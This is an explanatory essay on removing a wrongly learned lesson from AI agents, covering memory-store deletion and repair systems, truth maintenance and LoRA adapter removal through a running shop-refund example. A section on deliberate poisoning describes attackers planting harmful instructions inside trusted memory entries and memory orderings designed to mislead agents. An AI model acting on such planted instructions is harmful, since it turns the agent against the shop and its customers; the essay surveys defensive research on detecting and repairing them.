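The hardest cases involve evidence that looks independent but isn't. From day 3, the agent passes every refund over $100 to a manager, who approves it and says so in the ticket. By day 30, dozens of tickets written by managers seem to confirm that these refunds go through a manager. A log of memory writes would record each one as a new observation from outside, yet managers wrote them only because the agent had learned the rule. Comparing the agent with a never-exposed twin would show this, provided the twin handled its own refunds over the same weeks, because its tickets would show refunds paid immediately.

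### A store designed for deletion

A designer who plans for deletion from the start can track some of these links. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) begins with failures in current products. In August 2026, a user told Google's Gemini that they lived in Paris, asked about a nearby river and museums, and then deleted every message that mentioned Paris. Answers about the Seine and the Louvre remained, and when the user later asked for help with a job application, Gemini named Paris as their preferred city. Microsoft's Copilot also referred to a fact after the user had removed it from the saved memories, because it was still in the chat history.

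Ohrimenko's system, DeLLM, assumes that any message in the model's context may have influenced the reply. For every reply, it therefore records which messages the model saw. To delete a message m, it removes the whole set

Dep(m) = {m} ∪ Dep(m′) for every reply m′ written with m in its context

In the shop, this would remove the day 3 line, every reply the agent wrote with that line in view, every reply it wrote with one of those replies in view, and so on.

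In an ordinary chatbot, each reply depends on the previous exchange, so under this rule deleting one message would mean deleting everything after it. DeLLM instead gives the model only the new message and up to five earlier ones that resemble it. Ohrimenko tested this with two small OpenAI models, gpt-4.1-nano and gpt-5-nano. In conversations with 100 invented people, both models answered every question about a chosen fact before its deletion and 2.5% afterwards. With no memory, they answered 1% and 1.7%. An ordinary agent that kept the conversation and was told to forget the fact still answered 96% and 98.5%. After the deletion, DeLLM still answered every question about the other facts.

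Deleting messages by similarity alone did much worse. In a smaller test with 20 of the people, Ohrimenko could match DeLLM's deletions only by loosening the similarity threshold so far that accuracy on the remaining facts fell from 100% to about 26%.

The narrow context can lower accuracy even when nobody deletes anything. On questions about long conversations between people, DeLLM scored 79% with gpt-4.1-nano, against 84% for the same model with the full conversation. With gpt-5-nano, it scored 69% against 76%. The search probably sometimes missed the message that contained the answer. On a collection of facts about invented authors, however, DeLLM scored 89% against 68% with gpt-4.1-nano and 84% against 82% with gpt-5-nano, perhaps because the narrow context left out irrelevant facts.

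Deletion could remove far more useful material in daily use than in these tests, where the agent mostly acknowledged short facts and few later replies depended on them. The shop's agent would retrieve the refund rule for every large refund, so deleting the rule would also remove replies in which the agent had worked out something useful about the courier, even if the never-exposed agent would have worked out the same thing. Ohrimenko suggests showing users the full list before deleting anything, and rebuilding summaries from their remaining sources. Rebuilding is the starting point for algorithms that repair descendants.

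DeLLM can also remove too little, because it tracks only what the model writes. If a user says "I live in Paris" and later mentions running beside the Seine, the system records no link between the two messages. It would also miss the managers' tickets for the same reason.

### Facts are easier to test than habits

Saleh, Zhang and Ohrimenko all test whether an agent can still produce a fact. Their tests are easy to score because the questions have right answers, but they don't test habits such as the refund rule. After a deletion, the agent might truthfully say that it knows of no such rule and still pass a $140 refund to a manager, because the case notes in its context all end that way. A test of the undo would have to give the agent refunds to handle and compare its actions with the twin's.

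There is less evidence on procedures. Lin, Hao and colleagues describe an experiment by Shang and colleagues in which an agent repeatedly distilled new skills from its earlier work, some of it done with harmful skills. Removing the harmful skills recovered little of the agent's lost performance. Also removing every skill descended from them, with perfect knowledge of which ones those were, recovered more, but not all of it.

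## Repairing what was built on a bad memory

By day 30 the false refund rule has affected weekly summaries, a refund procedure and many case notes. Deleting all of these along with the day 3 line would remove the rule, but also much that the never-exposed agent would have, such as the summaries' mentions of the courier's slow tracking page. A repair program therefore has to decide which derived memories to withdraw, which to keep and which to rewrite without the rule.

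### Beliefs with recorded reasons

Computer scientists met this problem long before language models. Jon Doyle's *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979) describes a program that stores the beliefs of a reasoning system together with the justifications for each one. A justification has two lists: I, the beliefs that must hold, and O, the beliefs that must not. Doyle's program marks a belief as "in" (currently accepted) or "out" by this rule:

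b is in ⟺ for some justification (I, O) of b, every belief in I is in and every belief in O is out

When someone retracts a belief, the program rechecks every belief that depends on it, directly or indirectly, and drops only those with no satisfied justification left.

Suppose the shop's store contains the record "Large refunds can take several days". One justification is the false rule, because managers are slow to answer. Another is a notice from the payment company that card refunds take three to five days. If the engineers retract the rule, the record stays, because the notice alone justifies it. The never-exposed agent would also have read the notice, so keeping the record is correct.

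Doyle's program also does not let beliefs support each other in a circle. If the rule rested only on the case notes and the case notes only on the rule, the program would drop both. The list O is for cases where a bad belief has pushed out a good one. Suppose the agent retired an old note, "Refund faulty items at once", on day 3 because it clashed with the new rule. If O for that note contains the rule, retracting the rule brings the note back. Deleting the rule and everything derived from it would not, because the old note was never derived from the rule.

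Language-model agents don't write justifications of this kind. A provenance log can show that the model had both the day 3 line and the courier note in its context when it wrote a summary, but not whether the summary needed both or whether either would have been enough. Doyle's rule separates these cases because a belief stands only if it has at least one justification in which every item holds. A repair program that has only a log must guess, and a wrong guess deletes good records or keeps bad ones.

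### How one record becomes many

An agent can spread a mistake without copying the sentence that contains it. Many agents store each finished task as a request and a response, and retrieve the most similar pairs as examples for a new task. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that the more a new request resembled a retrieved one, the more the agent's response resembled the stored response, which they call experience-following.

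Some of this would happen anyway, because similar requests often have similar right answers. But agents whose stores held many flawed records also did much worse when the retrieved requests were very similar to the new one, as we would expect if the agents were copying the flaws.

The experiments used three agents, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini. One writes code to answer questions about hospital records, one plans the path of a car and one identifies attacks on a computer network. Each began with 100 or 180 stored examples and then worked through 1,200 to 2,392 tasks under different rules about what to store.

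| What the agent added to its store | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every finished task | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Tasks that a model judged to be done well | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Tasks that passed a check against the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Two of the agents did worse when they stored everything than when they stored nothing, and the third did almost the same either way. Xiong and colleagues recommend checking each task before storing it.

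That advice would not have stopped the refund rule. When the agent passes a $180 refund to a manager, the manager approves it and the customer gets the money, so a check on the outcome would count the task as a success. The note "$180, escalated" then goes into the store as a good example, and the agent retrieves it when it handles the next large request. A repair therefore has to deal with the case notes as well as the rule and the procedure.

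### Withdrawing everything, then rebuilding

Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MemoRepair*, describe a program that does this for a whole store. It handles three events: someone deletes a record, someone corrects it, or a tool changes so that stored instructions for using it no longer work. The repair has five steps:

1. **Trace.** The program keeps a graph of the store. An influence edge runs from record u to record v if the agent used u to produce v. Links between records that merely resemble each other help the search but play no part in the repair. Starting from the set F of bad records, the program follows the influence edges as far as they lead. The result is the cascade, C(F), which contains F and everything derived from it.
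2. **Withdraw.** It takes the entire cascade out of service before it repairs anything, so the agent can't act on a bad record in the meantime.
3. **Sort.** For each derived record, it works out whether the remaining material is enough to produce a new version. That material consists of the records outside the cascade and, after a correction, the corrected record. The program can recompute a stored result or have a model rewrite a summary or procedure, and for a skill held in model weights it uses an unlearning method. If too little material remains, the record stays out.
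4. **Select.** It chooses which of the possible rebuilds are worth their cost.
5. **Check and republish.** It carries out those rebuilds in order, tests each new version and returns to service only the ones that pass. If one fails, every record that needed it stays out as well.

Of five records in the shop's memory store, the day 3 line is the bad one. The agent wrote the week 1 summary from that line and the week's other notes, and it wrote the refund procedure from the summary. It then used the procedure to write a reply template, "We have passed your request to a manager", and a case note on day 9, "$180, escalated".

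When the engineers delete the day 3 line, MemoRepair also withdraws the four records it influenced. The courier note stays in service because no influence edge leads from the line to the note. The case note can't be restored, since the escalation it describes happened only because of the procedure. A model can restore the other three records by rewriting the summary from the week's remaining notes, the procedure from the new summary, and the template from the new procedure.

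### Choosing what to rebuild

Each rebuild takes model calls and testing, so Zhao and colleagues give every candidate i a value wᵢ and a cost cᵢ. The program then solves

maximise Σ (wᵢ − λcᵢ) xᵢ

where xᵢ is 1 if it rebuilds record i and 0 if it doesn't. The constant λ sets how heavily cost counts, and the main experiments use 0.3. There is one further condition: xᵢ ≤ xⱼ whenever rebuilding i requires the new version of j. The program can't rebuild the procedure, for example, while leaving the summary withdrawn.

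With some invented values and costs, the shop's three candidates look like this:

| Record | Requires | Value | Cost | Value − 0.3 × cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 summary | Nothing withdrawn | 2 | 10 | −1 |
| Refund procedure | New summary | 5 | 10 | +2 |
| Reply template | New procedure | 1 | 5 | −0.5 |

The summary isn't worth rebuilding on its own, but the procedure depends on it, and rebuilding both scores +1. Adding the template would lower the total to +0.5, and rebuilding nothing scores 0, so the program rebuilds only the summary and the procedure.

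Three candidates allow only a few combinations, but forty could allow up to a trillion. Zhao and colleagues avoid listing them by turning the choice into a minimum-cut problem, using an equivalence that Jean-Claude Picard published in 1976. Imagine a network of pipes between a source and a sink:

- A pipe runs from the source to each record with a positive score, with a capacity equal to that score. Here, one pipe of capacity 2 leads to the procedure.
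- A pipe runs from each record with a negative score to the sink, with a capacity equal to the size of the loss. The summary's pipe has capacity 1 and the template's has capacity 0.5.
- A pipe of unlimited capacity runs from each record to every record it requires, so from the template to the procedure and from the procedure to the summary.

The task is to block all flow from the source to the sink by cutting pipes with the smallest total capacity. Water can flow from the source to the procedure, then to the summary and into the sink. The pipe into the procedure has capacity 2, but the pipe from the summary to the sink has capacity 1, so the second is the one to cut. Water from the source then still reaches the procedure and the summary, and these are the records to rebuild. Their combined score is the sum of the positive scores minus the capacity of the cut, 2 − 1 = 1, as before. Standard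 algorithms find the cut with the smallest capacity quickly, even in large networks.

When Zhao and colleagues reduced the tests in the last step to a format check, 88.6% of the new versions that should have failed got through. When they checked only performance on earlier tasks, 29.8% did. The full set of checks let none through.

### No exposure, but few records rebuilt

Zhao and colleagues tested MemoRepair on stored material from ToolBench, which records agents calling online services, and MemoryArena, which contains long tasks spread over several sessions. They compared it with six existing memory systems, including mem0. After a deletion, correction or tool change, those systems left between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected records in service, and between 92.4% and 99.7% of the agent's later actions used invalid information. With MemoRepair, both figures were 0%.

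MemoRepair scored zero because it withdraws everything that the log connects to the bad record, and the researchers gave it a complete log. Withdrawing the cascade without rebuilding anything also scored zero. The six other systems have no step for withdrawing a cascade, so their results show that the problem is common but are a weak benchmark for solving it. A better measure of MemoRepair is how much it rebuilt. The table gives the share of rebuild candidates that returned to service, with the result of attempting every feasible rebuild in brackets.

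| Event | ToolBench | MemoryArena |
|---|---|---|
| Record deleted | 22.4% (24.6%) | 5.1% (5.5%) |
| Record corrected | 45.1% (48.8%) | 33.1% (35.6%) |
| Tool changed | 36.5% (38.7%) | 17.0% (18.4%) |

These percentages leave out derived records that the program had already classed as impossible to rebuild, so the share of all derived records could be lower still. The percentages are low because the material needed for rebuilding was missing, not because of the selection rule, which kept 91% to 94% of what the exhaustive approach achieved for 57% to 76% of the cost. In MemoryArena, most records derived from a deleted one needed it as a direct input, and nothing could take its place.

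Corrections did better because the corrected record fills that gap. The shop would therefore be better off replacing the day 3 line with its actual refund policy. The never-exposed agent had that policy from the start, so the replacement gives the repaired agent no information that the never-exposed agent lacked.

A record that stays out of service may be a loss or may be correct, depending on whether the never-exposed agent would have a record like it. That agent would have no note saying "$180, escalated", so leaving that note out is correct. It would have a week 1 summary, so having none is a loss. After deletions in MemoryArena, about 95 of every 100 candidates stayed out, and the published figures don't show how many of those were losses.

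Zhao and colleagues calculate their task score by counting records, not by observing agents at work. Each task's score starts at 1 and falls by the share of affected records that have no valid new version, then by half the share still in use in their old form. Leaving an outdated record in use therefore always scores worse than withdrawing it. But a shop might reasonably prefer a refund procedure with one bad line to no procedure at all, at least until the new one is ready.

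### What a missing link costs

The zero exposure also disappears quickly once the log has gaps. Zhao and colleagues randomly removed influence edges and measured how many affected records stayed in service:

| Edges missing from the log | Affected records left in service |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.6% |
| 1% | 17.7% |
| 2% | 34.2% |
| 5% | 61.8% |

If the log is missing a link, MemoRepair misses everything downstream of it. For example, without the link between the week 1 summary and the refund procedure, MemoRepair withdraws the summary but not the procedure, the template or any case note written with the procedure in view.

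Long chains would produce an effect of roughly this size. Suppose the program can reach a record only through a chain of 20 edges, each with a 99% chance of being in the log. The whole chain is intact with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, so the program misses the record about 18% of the time. With 5% of edges missing, it misses the record about 64% of the time. Real cascades branch and rejoin, so this is only a rough picture, but it suggests that a log must become more complete as an agent builds longer chains of memories.

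MemoRepair could close many of these gaps by recording everything in the model's context as an influence, as DeLLM does, but it would then withdraw more good material.

### Keeping records that have other support

MemoRepair treats every input as essential. If one of the ten notes behind a summary is bad, it withdraws the summary and restores it only if it can rebuild it. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, try to keep such records in place. They also repair the steps that led from a bad memory to a wrong answer, including the agent's plans and tool calls.

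One of their test cases happens to concern refunds. A customer-support agent has a correct summary stating that an order has shipped and that its refund window is 30 days. A later update changes the window to 45 days, and the agent repeats this to the customer. Someone has already identified the updated summary as faulty. The repair program then does the following:

1. It finds the step that wrote the faulty summary and follows the recorded dependencies forward from there. This leads to 21 items: the faulty summary, four other memories, and 16 steps such as searches, claims and answers.
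2. It checks which of these have support from elsewhere. All four of the other memories do, so they stay.
3. It deletes the faulty summary and marks the unsupported steps as invalid.
4. It reruns the step that wrote the summary, which now gives 30 days, and then the steps needed for the customer's last question.
5. It produces a new answer, which also gives 30 days.

The program does not rerun invalid steps that have no bearing on the last answer. This saves model calls.

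For claims, plans, answers and changes to memory, the support check is a short formula. Let F be the faulty memories and A₀ everything that depends on them. A step v has trusted support if

there is some p in Pred(v) with p ∉ F ∪ A₀ and p not a user message

Pred(v) is the set of memories, claims, tool results and messages that the step cites. Because p must lie outside A₀, two suspect items can't be used to support each other. Doyle built in the same protection against circular support. For derived memories, the program searches further back for a trusted origin, and in that search a user message does count.

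The program's weakness is that it keeps anything with at least one sound source. Wang and colleagues give the example of a travel plan that fixes both a destination and a budget. If a sound memory supports the destination, the program keeps the whole plan, even if the budget came from the faulty memory. In Doyle's terms, it treats one item from the list I as if it were a separate justification. The shop's week 1 summary draws on the day 3 line and the courier note. Because the courier note is sound, the program would keep the whole summary, including the false rule.

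This check also misses the circular evidence in the shop example. When the agent looks up a ticket in which a manager approved a large refund, the log records the ticket as a new observation from outside. Unless someone has also recorded that the agent sent the refund to the manager, the check counts the ticket as independent evidence for the rule that led to it.

In the main experiment the program examined 143 derived memories and found trusted support for 141. It withdrew none of the 143, because it keeps even an unsupported memory unless that memory contains a telling detail, such as a number or date, that appears in the faulty memory and in none of the sound ones. The experiment is therefore a weak test of cleaning up derived memories. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it mostly tests deleting memories already known to be faulty and rerunning the steps that wrote them.

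### Right once, then wrong again

The experiment used 150 invented cases in shopping, travel and customer support, each with at least one planted fault that changes the agent's final answer. It identified the faulty memories for every method. The strongest competing method was LLM-judge repair, in which a language model reads the faulty records and steps and writes its own repair plan.

Wang and colleagues measured recovery, the share of cases in which the repaired agent answered the last question correctly. They then started a fresh agent with only the repaired store and asked it the same question. Recurrence is the share of recovered cases in which this second answer was wrong. All results below come from GPT-4o.

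| Repair | Recovery | Recurrence | Model calls per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the whole store | 40.7% | 19.7% | 4.0 |
| LLM-judge repair | 77.3% | 12.1% | 9.8 |
| Dependency-guided repair | 85.3% | 26.6% | 5.7 |
| Dependency-guided repair, rerunning every step it can | 84.0% | 7.1% | 24.0 |

Dependency-guided repair fixed the most answers, but more than a quarter of them failed again. Multiplying the recovery rate by the share of fixed answers that didn't fail again gives a rough figure for lasting repairs: 63% for dependency-guided repair, 68% for LLM-judge repair and 78% for the version that reruns everything. That version needs about four times as many model calls as the one of the three that needs the fewest.

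Most of the recurrences came from stale memories, such as a preference for economy flights that a newer one for business class should have replaced. The program recovered 94.1% of these cases, but 78.1% of the recovered ones failed again, compared with none when the fault was a corrupted value. The stale cases probably failed again because the newer preference was missing from the store. The first repair could still use the original conversation to answer correctly, but the fresh agent had only the store. Rerunning all the steps gives the agent another chance to write down what it had missed.

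The ranking also depends on the model. With Gemini-3.6-Flash, recurrence was 9.1% for dependency-guided repair and 10.8% for LLM-judge repair, and with Qwen3.6-27B, 6.1% and 19.6%. The high figure of 26.6% may therefore be due as much to GPT-4o as to the method. Each result comes from a single run.

On a harder set of 50 cases, most with several corrupted memories, dependency-guided repair recovered 68.0% and the next best method recovered 54.0%. Of the dependency-guided repairs, 5.9% failed again. The support check contributed little in the main experiment. Without it, recovery rose slightly to 88.0%, but the program lost 1.4% of the sound memories and needed 14% more model calls.

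The refund rule would be harder to repair than these cases. Wang and colleagues planted their faults by altering the store, so rerunning the step that wrote a faulty memory usually starts from sound inputs. The shop's agent, however, drew a wrong conclusion from two real conversations. If the program deletes the day 3 line and reruns the step that wrote it, the model will read those conversations again and may reach the same conclusion. To match the never-exposed agent, the engineers must also withhold the $140 conversation.

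### Repair after deliberate poisoning

Security researchers study the same problem when an attacker plants the bad memory. *PurgeBench*, a test that Munirathinam (2026), in *memorywire*, describes and uses, puts 30 harmful entries into a memory store, runs a cleanup and scores the result:

RC = 2·ER·UR / (ER + UR) × RR

ER (eradication) measures how thoroughly the cleanup removed the harmful entries. UR measures how useful the store remains, and RR measures how well it resists the poison's return. The first part of the formula is the harmonic mean of ER and UR, which is zero if either is zero. Doing nothing therefore scores zero because it removes no harmful entries, and so does wiping the store, because nothing useful survives.

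The best of seven cleanup procedures scored 0.64 by deleting every entry from an untrusted source, which removed four of the five classes of poison. A procedure that scanned the text for suspicious content scored only 0.036, because its detectors look for things like leaked passwords and typical attack phrases, while the poisoned entries read like ordinary facts. Munirathinam built both the benchmark and the winning software, so an independent test would be useful.

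No automatic procedure short of destroying the store worked on the fifth class. In these "entangled" entries, a harmful instruction is embedded in a legitimate memory from a trusted source, so deleting the entry also deletes the good information. Munirathinam's software sets suspected entangled entries aside for a person to review, and the paper suggests that future tools might cut out only the harmful passage.

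The shop's week 1 summary is a natural example of an entangled entry. Deleting by source wouldn't help with the day 3 line either. That line was an honest mistake that came from the shop's own agent and a real conversation with a customer, so there is no suspicious source to search for.

Selective repairs often fail by losing good records. *MemSecBench* (2026) tested 24 combinations of memory system, agent software and language model. It counted a repair as successful only if the harmful memory was gone and the harmless ones remained. After successful attacks, 56.1% of repairs met both conditions. More of the failures came from damage to harmless memories than from harmful memories that survived.

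### The same experiences in a different order

A rebuilt memory store may differ from that of an agent never exposed to the bad memory, even if the program has a complete log, withdraws exactly the right records and rebuilds them all from sound material. This is because what an agent remembers can depend on the order in which it processed its experiences.

In *MemForm*, a study of attacks on memory, Pan, Shao and colleagues (2026) had an agent read a series of experiences and condense them into lasting guidance for later decisions. In one set of tests, they changed only the order of the experiences, keeping the experiences themselves, the model and the procedure for updating memory the same. They counted only questions that the agent answered properly both with no memory and with the memory it had formed in the original order.

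Orders that the researchers had designed to mislead produced the intended bad answer in 37% to 95% of multiple-choice questions, depending on the model. A repair program wouldn't choose an order to cause harm, so their comparison with random orders is more relevant:

| Order of the same experiences | DeepSeek-V4-Flash: still answered properly | Claude-Sonnet-5: still answered properly |
|---|---|---|
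| Random | 77.5% | 83.5% |
| Designed to mislead | 42.1% | 62.4% |

With a random order, roughly one answer in five changed. Some of this may be variation between runs, and the test exaggerates the effect because it used only questions the agent had answered correctly with the original order. The size of the effect also depends on how the agent updates its memory and on which experience comes last. Even so, the test shows that the same experiences don't guarantee the same behaviour.

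The never-exposed standard allows for chance, so the rebuilt store needn't be identical. But changing the order can make some versions of the store much more likely than they would have been.

This affects the shop because MemoRepair would rewrite the week 1 summary on day 30. The never-exposed agent would have written it on day 7 and then read it while writing the summaries for weeks 2, 3 and 4. Suppose a note from day 5 says that the kettle ships with the wrong lid, and one from day 20 says that the supplier has fixed this. An agent that reads them in that order will probably record that the problem is over. If it reads the day 5 note last during a rebuild, it may start warning customers about a problem that the supplier has already fixed.

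Engineers can avoid this by restoring the day 2 snapshot and replaying the later experiences in their original order, leaving out the $140 conversation. This is the most faithful repair available for a memory store, but the agent must write 27 days of memories again, and the repair is possible only if someone kept the original conversations as well as the summaries.

The large refunds that went through a manager because of the rule also complicate a replay. If the engineers keep those conversations, the agent may learn the rule from them again. Without them, the agent has almost no experience of large refunds, while the never-exposed agent would have four weeks of it.

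Pan and colleagues' tests suggest that such a gap can matter. When they formed memories from experiences chosen to mislead, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 28.8% of the questions correctly, against 96.2% when it had the full set. An accidental gap would probably do less damage. But the shop can't fill its gap by rebuilding, because the missing notes would describe refunds that its agent never paid without a manager.

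## Removing an adapter: when it is exact and when it is not

Repairing a memory store is slow because the agent has copied the bad lesson into many other records. An adapter seems to avoid this problem. One small file holds everything the model has learned in training since the shop installed it, and an engineer can detach that file in seconds. The resulting agent may still differ from one that was never exposed to the lesson, depending on what else the model learned while the adapter was attached.

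### Why detaching an adapter restores the base model

With LoRA, the model passes each input x through the frozen weights and the adapter separately, then adds the two results. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Low-Rank Adaptation for Foundation Models*, write this as

f(x) = W₀x + (α/r)BAx

where α/r is the fixed scaling factor. If the software stops computing the second term, the model's output is W₀x again, and because W₀ stayed frozen, it contains exactly the numbers it contained before training began. Nobody has to estimate what the adapter changed or train the model in reverse. It makes no difference how long the adapter trained.

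Other adapter designs share this property. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) describes one that inserts a matrix U after selected blocks of the model, so that a block's output h becomes Uh. U starts as the identity matrix, which leaves h unchanged, and training alters only U. Removing U therefore restores the block's original computation.

Easy removal is a drawback for that adapter because it is meant to make a model forget something. The unwanted knowledge is still in the frozen weights, so it returns when someone detaches the adapter. If the refund rule were in the shop's base model, an adapter could only hide it.

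### Measuring how much behaviour comes back

Konduru (2026), in *On the Structural Limitations of Weight-Based Neural Adaptation*, gives this kind of removal a formal description. The model has core weights θ, which stay frozen, and adapter weights φ. The unload operation, K, deletes the adapter and leaves the core alone:

K: (θ, φ) → (θ, ∅)

To measure the result, Konduru compares the probabilities that two versions of a model give to each possible output. The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. Let f₀ be the original model, f_adapt the model after training and f_rec the model after the attempted undo. The recoverability factor is

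RF = 1 − D_KL(f₀ ‖ f_rec) / D_KL(f₀ ‖ f_adapt)

For example, if training moves the model a distance of 0.8 from the original and the undo reduces that distance to 0.2, RF is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75. RF is 1 for a perfect undo and 0 for one that changes nothing.

Konduru tested two versions of the open model Qwen2.5, with 1.5 and 3 billion weights. After unloading the adapter, the divergence from the original model was below 0.000001, the limit set for numerical precision, so RF was 1. Direct changes to the weights left these divergences:

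| Size of the weight change | 1.5 billion weights | 3 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| 0.01 | 6.35 | 8.78 |
| 0.05 | 14.75 | 15.58 |

RF was 0 in every row.

The formula for f(x) predicts the adapter result, but some of the other figures are less reliable. Konduru also removed the adapter's influence gradually and found exact recovery only past a threshold. Below that threshold, the divergence jumps up and down, and one value on a second measure is 9.63, although that measure can't exceed about 0.69. A later table lists 10% to 40% recovery for direct weight changes instead of 0, and includes a 7-billion-weight model that is missing from the description of the experiment.

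### Irreversible only without a copy

Konduru concludes that direct weight changes are "structurally irreversible", meaning that no general procedure can restore the original behaviour without a checkpoint or retraining. The exception for checkpoints matters because, in the experiment, the model with direct weight changes had no saved copy to return to. Its divergence was therefore the same before and after the "reset", so the numerator and denominator of the fraction were equal and RF had to be 0.

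The adapter, by contrast, left the old weights intact because the base was frozen. If Konduru had saved a checkpoint before changing the weights directly, restoring it would also have given an RF of 1. The experiment therefore compares keeping the old weights with discarding them, and doesn't show that knowledge in an adapter is inherently easier to undo.

The practical advantage of adapters is that keeping the old weights takes little extra storage. At the sizes Hu and colleagues reported for GPT-3, a base model and ten alternative adapters take up about 350.35 gigabytes, compared with 3,850 gigabytes for the same base and ten full checkpoints.

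The experiment also doesn't test the case that matters most for an agent, which is removing one lesson while keeping what the model learned afterwards. Konduru measured the original model, trained the adapter, unloaded it and measured again, with no further training in between. The study explicitly excludes several adapters working together. Its RF of 1 therefore shows only that a team can return to the base model. A test of the missing case would train a second adapter on top of the first, remove the first, and compare the result with a model trained with only the second.

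### When the adapter becomes part of the base

A team can also merge the adapter into the model by adding BA to W₀ and using the sum as the model's weights. The model then no longer has to compute two results for every input. The team can still undo the merge exactly if it keeps the original weights. The system in *MLUBench* (2026), for example, merges each adapter into a copy of the base model and leaves the base intact.

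A team that has the adapter file but not the base weights can subtract BA from the merged weights and come very close to the originals. The result may not be exact because computers round weights. Suppose, for simplicity, that a computer keeps three significant digits, the weight is 1.00 and the adapter adds 0.004. The sum rounds to 1.00, so subtracting 0.004 gives 0.996 instead of the original 1.00.

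Some methods for continual learning keep neither. Hickok (2025), in *Scalable Strategies for Continual Learning with Replay*, trains an image-recognition model on a series of tasks, each with its own new adapter. After task t, the training program merges the adapter into the current weights,

W_t = W_{t−1} + B_t A_t

then discards B_t and A_t and begins the next task. The result is a single model that can handle all the tasks without anyone telling it which one an image belongs to. In the setting where the model also had to retain its original training, merging adapters worked better than training all the weights whenever the program mixed in fewer old examples than new ones.

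However, undoing this is like undoing ordinary weight training. If the shop used this method every night, its day 30 weights would contain the sum of 30 adapters and no record of which part came from day 3. Keeping all 30 adapter files would only partly help, because the adapters from day 4 onwards would have been trained on weights that already included day 3's.

Even an unmerged adapter is tied to one exact version of its base model. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) examined four adapters offered for one version of the Mistral model and found that two came from a different version, with nothing to warn the user. If the shop replaces its base model on day 20, detaching an adapter on day 30 returns the shop to the new base, not the one it used on day 3. The shop needs to record which base each adapter was trained on, much as it needs to record where its memories came from.

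### When one adapter holds many lessons

The shop's engineers kept the base model frozen and never merged the adapter into it, but they trained that same adapter every night. Detaching it therefore returns the model to day 0, even further back than the day 2 snapshot.

If the shop saved a copy of the adapter each night, it could return to the one from day 2, though it would still lose 27 days of good learning. Thirty-one copies at 35 megabytes each take up about 1.1 gigabytes, so the shop could easily keep them all.

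As an adapter goes on training, later lessons overwrite earlier ones, but this doesn't necessarily return the model to its earlier state. *Towards Continual Motion-Language Agents* (2026) uses a single, continually updated adapter as its lower bound because of this overwriting. *Cross-Modal Forgetting and Transfer in Unified Multimodal Post-Training* (2026) describes an experiment on a model that handles both text and images. The researchers trained the same adapter three times in a row on different tasks, and repeated this in the opposite order. In one case, a later round of training left the model unable to produce a word of English, though it still drew images in the style it had learned. The damaged skill ended far below its level before the adapter first trained on it.

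The day 3 lesson might therefore survive 27 nights of further training, as the drawing style survived a later round, or it might disappear along with useful abilities. Engineers could try to find and subtract the lesson's share of the adapter. But training on several things together doesn't produce a simple sum of separate changes, as Tang, Tan and Khanna (2026) point out in *Unmerge*, so any such subtraction is an approximation.

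### When a second adapter builds on the first

One possible way to make lessons removable is to give each its own adapter. Suppose a shop's model outputs a single number, the days it tells a customer to wait for a card refund. The base model outputs 0. Adapter 1, trained on a misleading case, moves the output to 2. With adapter 1 still attached, the shop then trains adapter 2 on the payment company's records, which show that the right answer is 5.

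Call the two adapters' contributions a₁ and a₂. Training adapter 2 minimises the squared error

(0 + a₁ + a₂ − 5)²

Adapter 1 is frozen at a₁ = 2, so the error is smallest when a₂ = 3. The agent now outputs 0 + 2 + 3 = 5, which is correct.

If the engineers remove adapter 1, the agent answers 3. The never-exposed agent would answer 5, because its adapter 2 would have been trained directly on the base and learned to contribute the full 5. Both adapters work as designed and the base hasn't changed, but the undo fails because adapter 2 learned only the difference between the right answer and what the model already produced with adapter 1 attached.

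In this case, removing the bad adapter made a correct answer wrong, but keeping it can leave other answers altered. Suppose adapter 1 also moved the answer for store credit from 0 to 2, and adapter 2 never trained on store credit and doesn't affect it. With both adapters in place, the agent would answer 2, while the never-exposed agent would still answer 0.

| Question | Both adapters attached | Adapter 1 removed | Never-exposed agent |
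|---|---|---|---|
| Days to wait for a card refund | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Days to wait for store credit | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Neither version of the agent matches the never-exposed agent on both questions. A real model has many more outputs, and the effects of its adapters don't simply add up from input to output, so the errors would be harder to predict.

*Elytra* (2025) protects image-recognition systems against new attacks by adding security adapters one after another. Developers train each new adapter with all the earlier ones attached, which avoids a more complicated scheme for keeping them separate. This is sensible if the adapters are meant to stay. But if an early adapter later proves faulty, removing it changes the model that the later adapters were trained to fit.

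To get the never-exposed agent in the example, the shop must discard both adapters and retrain adapter 2 on the base alone. If there were 27 later adapters, the shop would have to retrain all 27, in order, from the original conversations.

### Switching off everything that came later

Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, designed a system around this dependence. They call it S3T. It divides the training data into slices and gives each slice a group of the model's layers, with a LoRA adapter in every layer:

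1. The adapters in the top group train on slice 1, with all the others switched off.
2. The top group's adapters freeze, and those in the next group down train on slices 1 and 2.
3. The next group trains on slices 1, 2 and 3, and so on until every group has trained.

Each group therefore depends on its own slice and all earlier ones, but not on later ones. When someone asks to delete an example from slice 3, S3T switches off group 3 and every group after it. Groups 1 and 2 were trained before slice 3 was used, so they are exactly as they would have been without it.

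This works badly when the unwanted example is in slice 1, because then every group has to go. S3T prepares for that by training several sets of adapters on the same slices in different orders. Suppose the shop divides its first four weeks into four slices and wants to remove the day 3 conversation, which is in week 1:

| Order of training | Weeks still in use after the deletion |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | None |
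| 4, 1, 2, 3 | 4 |
| 3, 4, 1, 2 | 3 and 4 |
| 2, 3, 4, 1 | 2, 3 and 4 |

The shop would switch to the last set and lose only the rest of week 1. If it then had to delete something from week 2, the best remaining set would be the third, which still has weeks 3 and 4.

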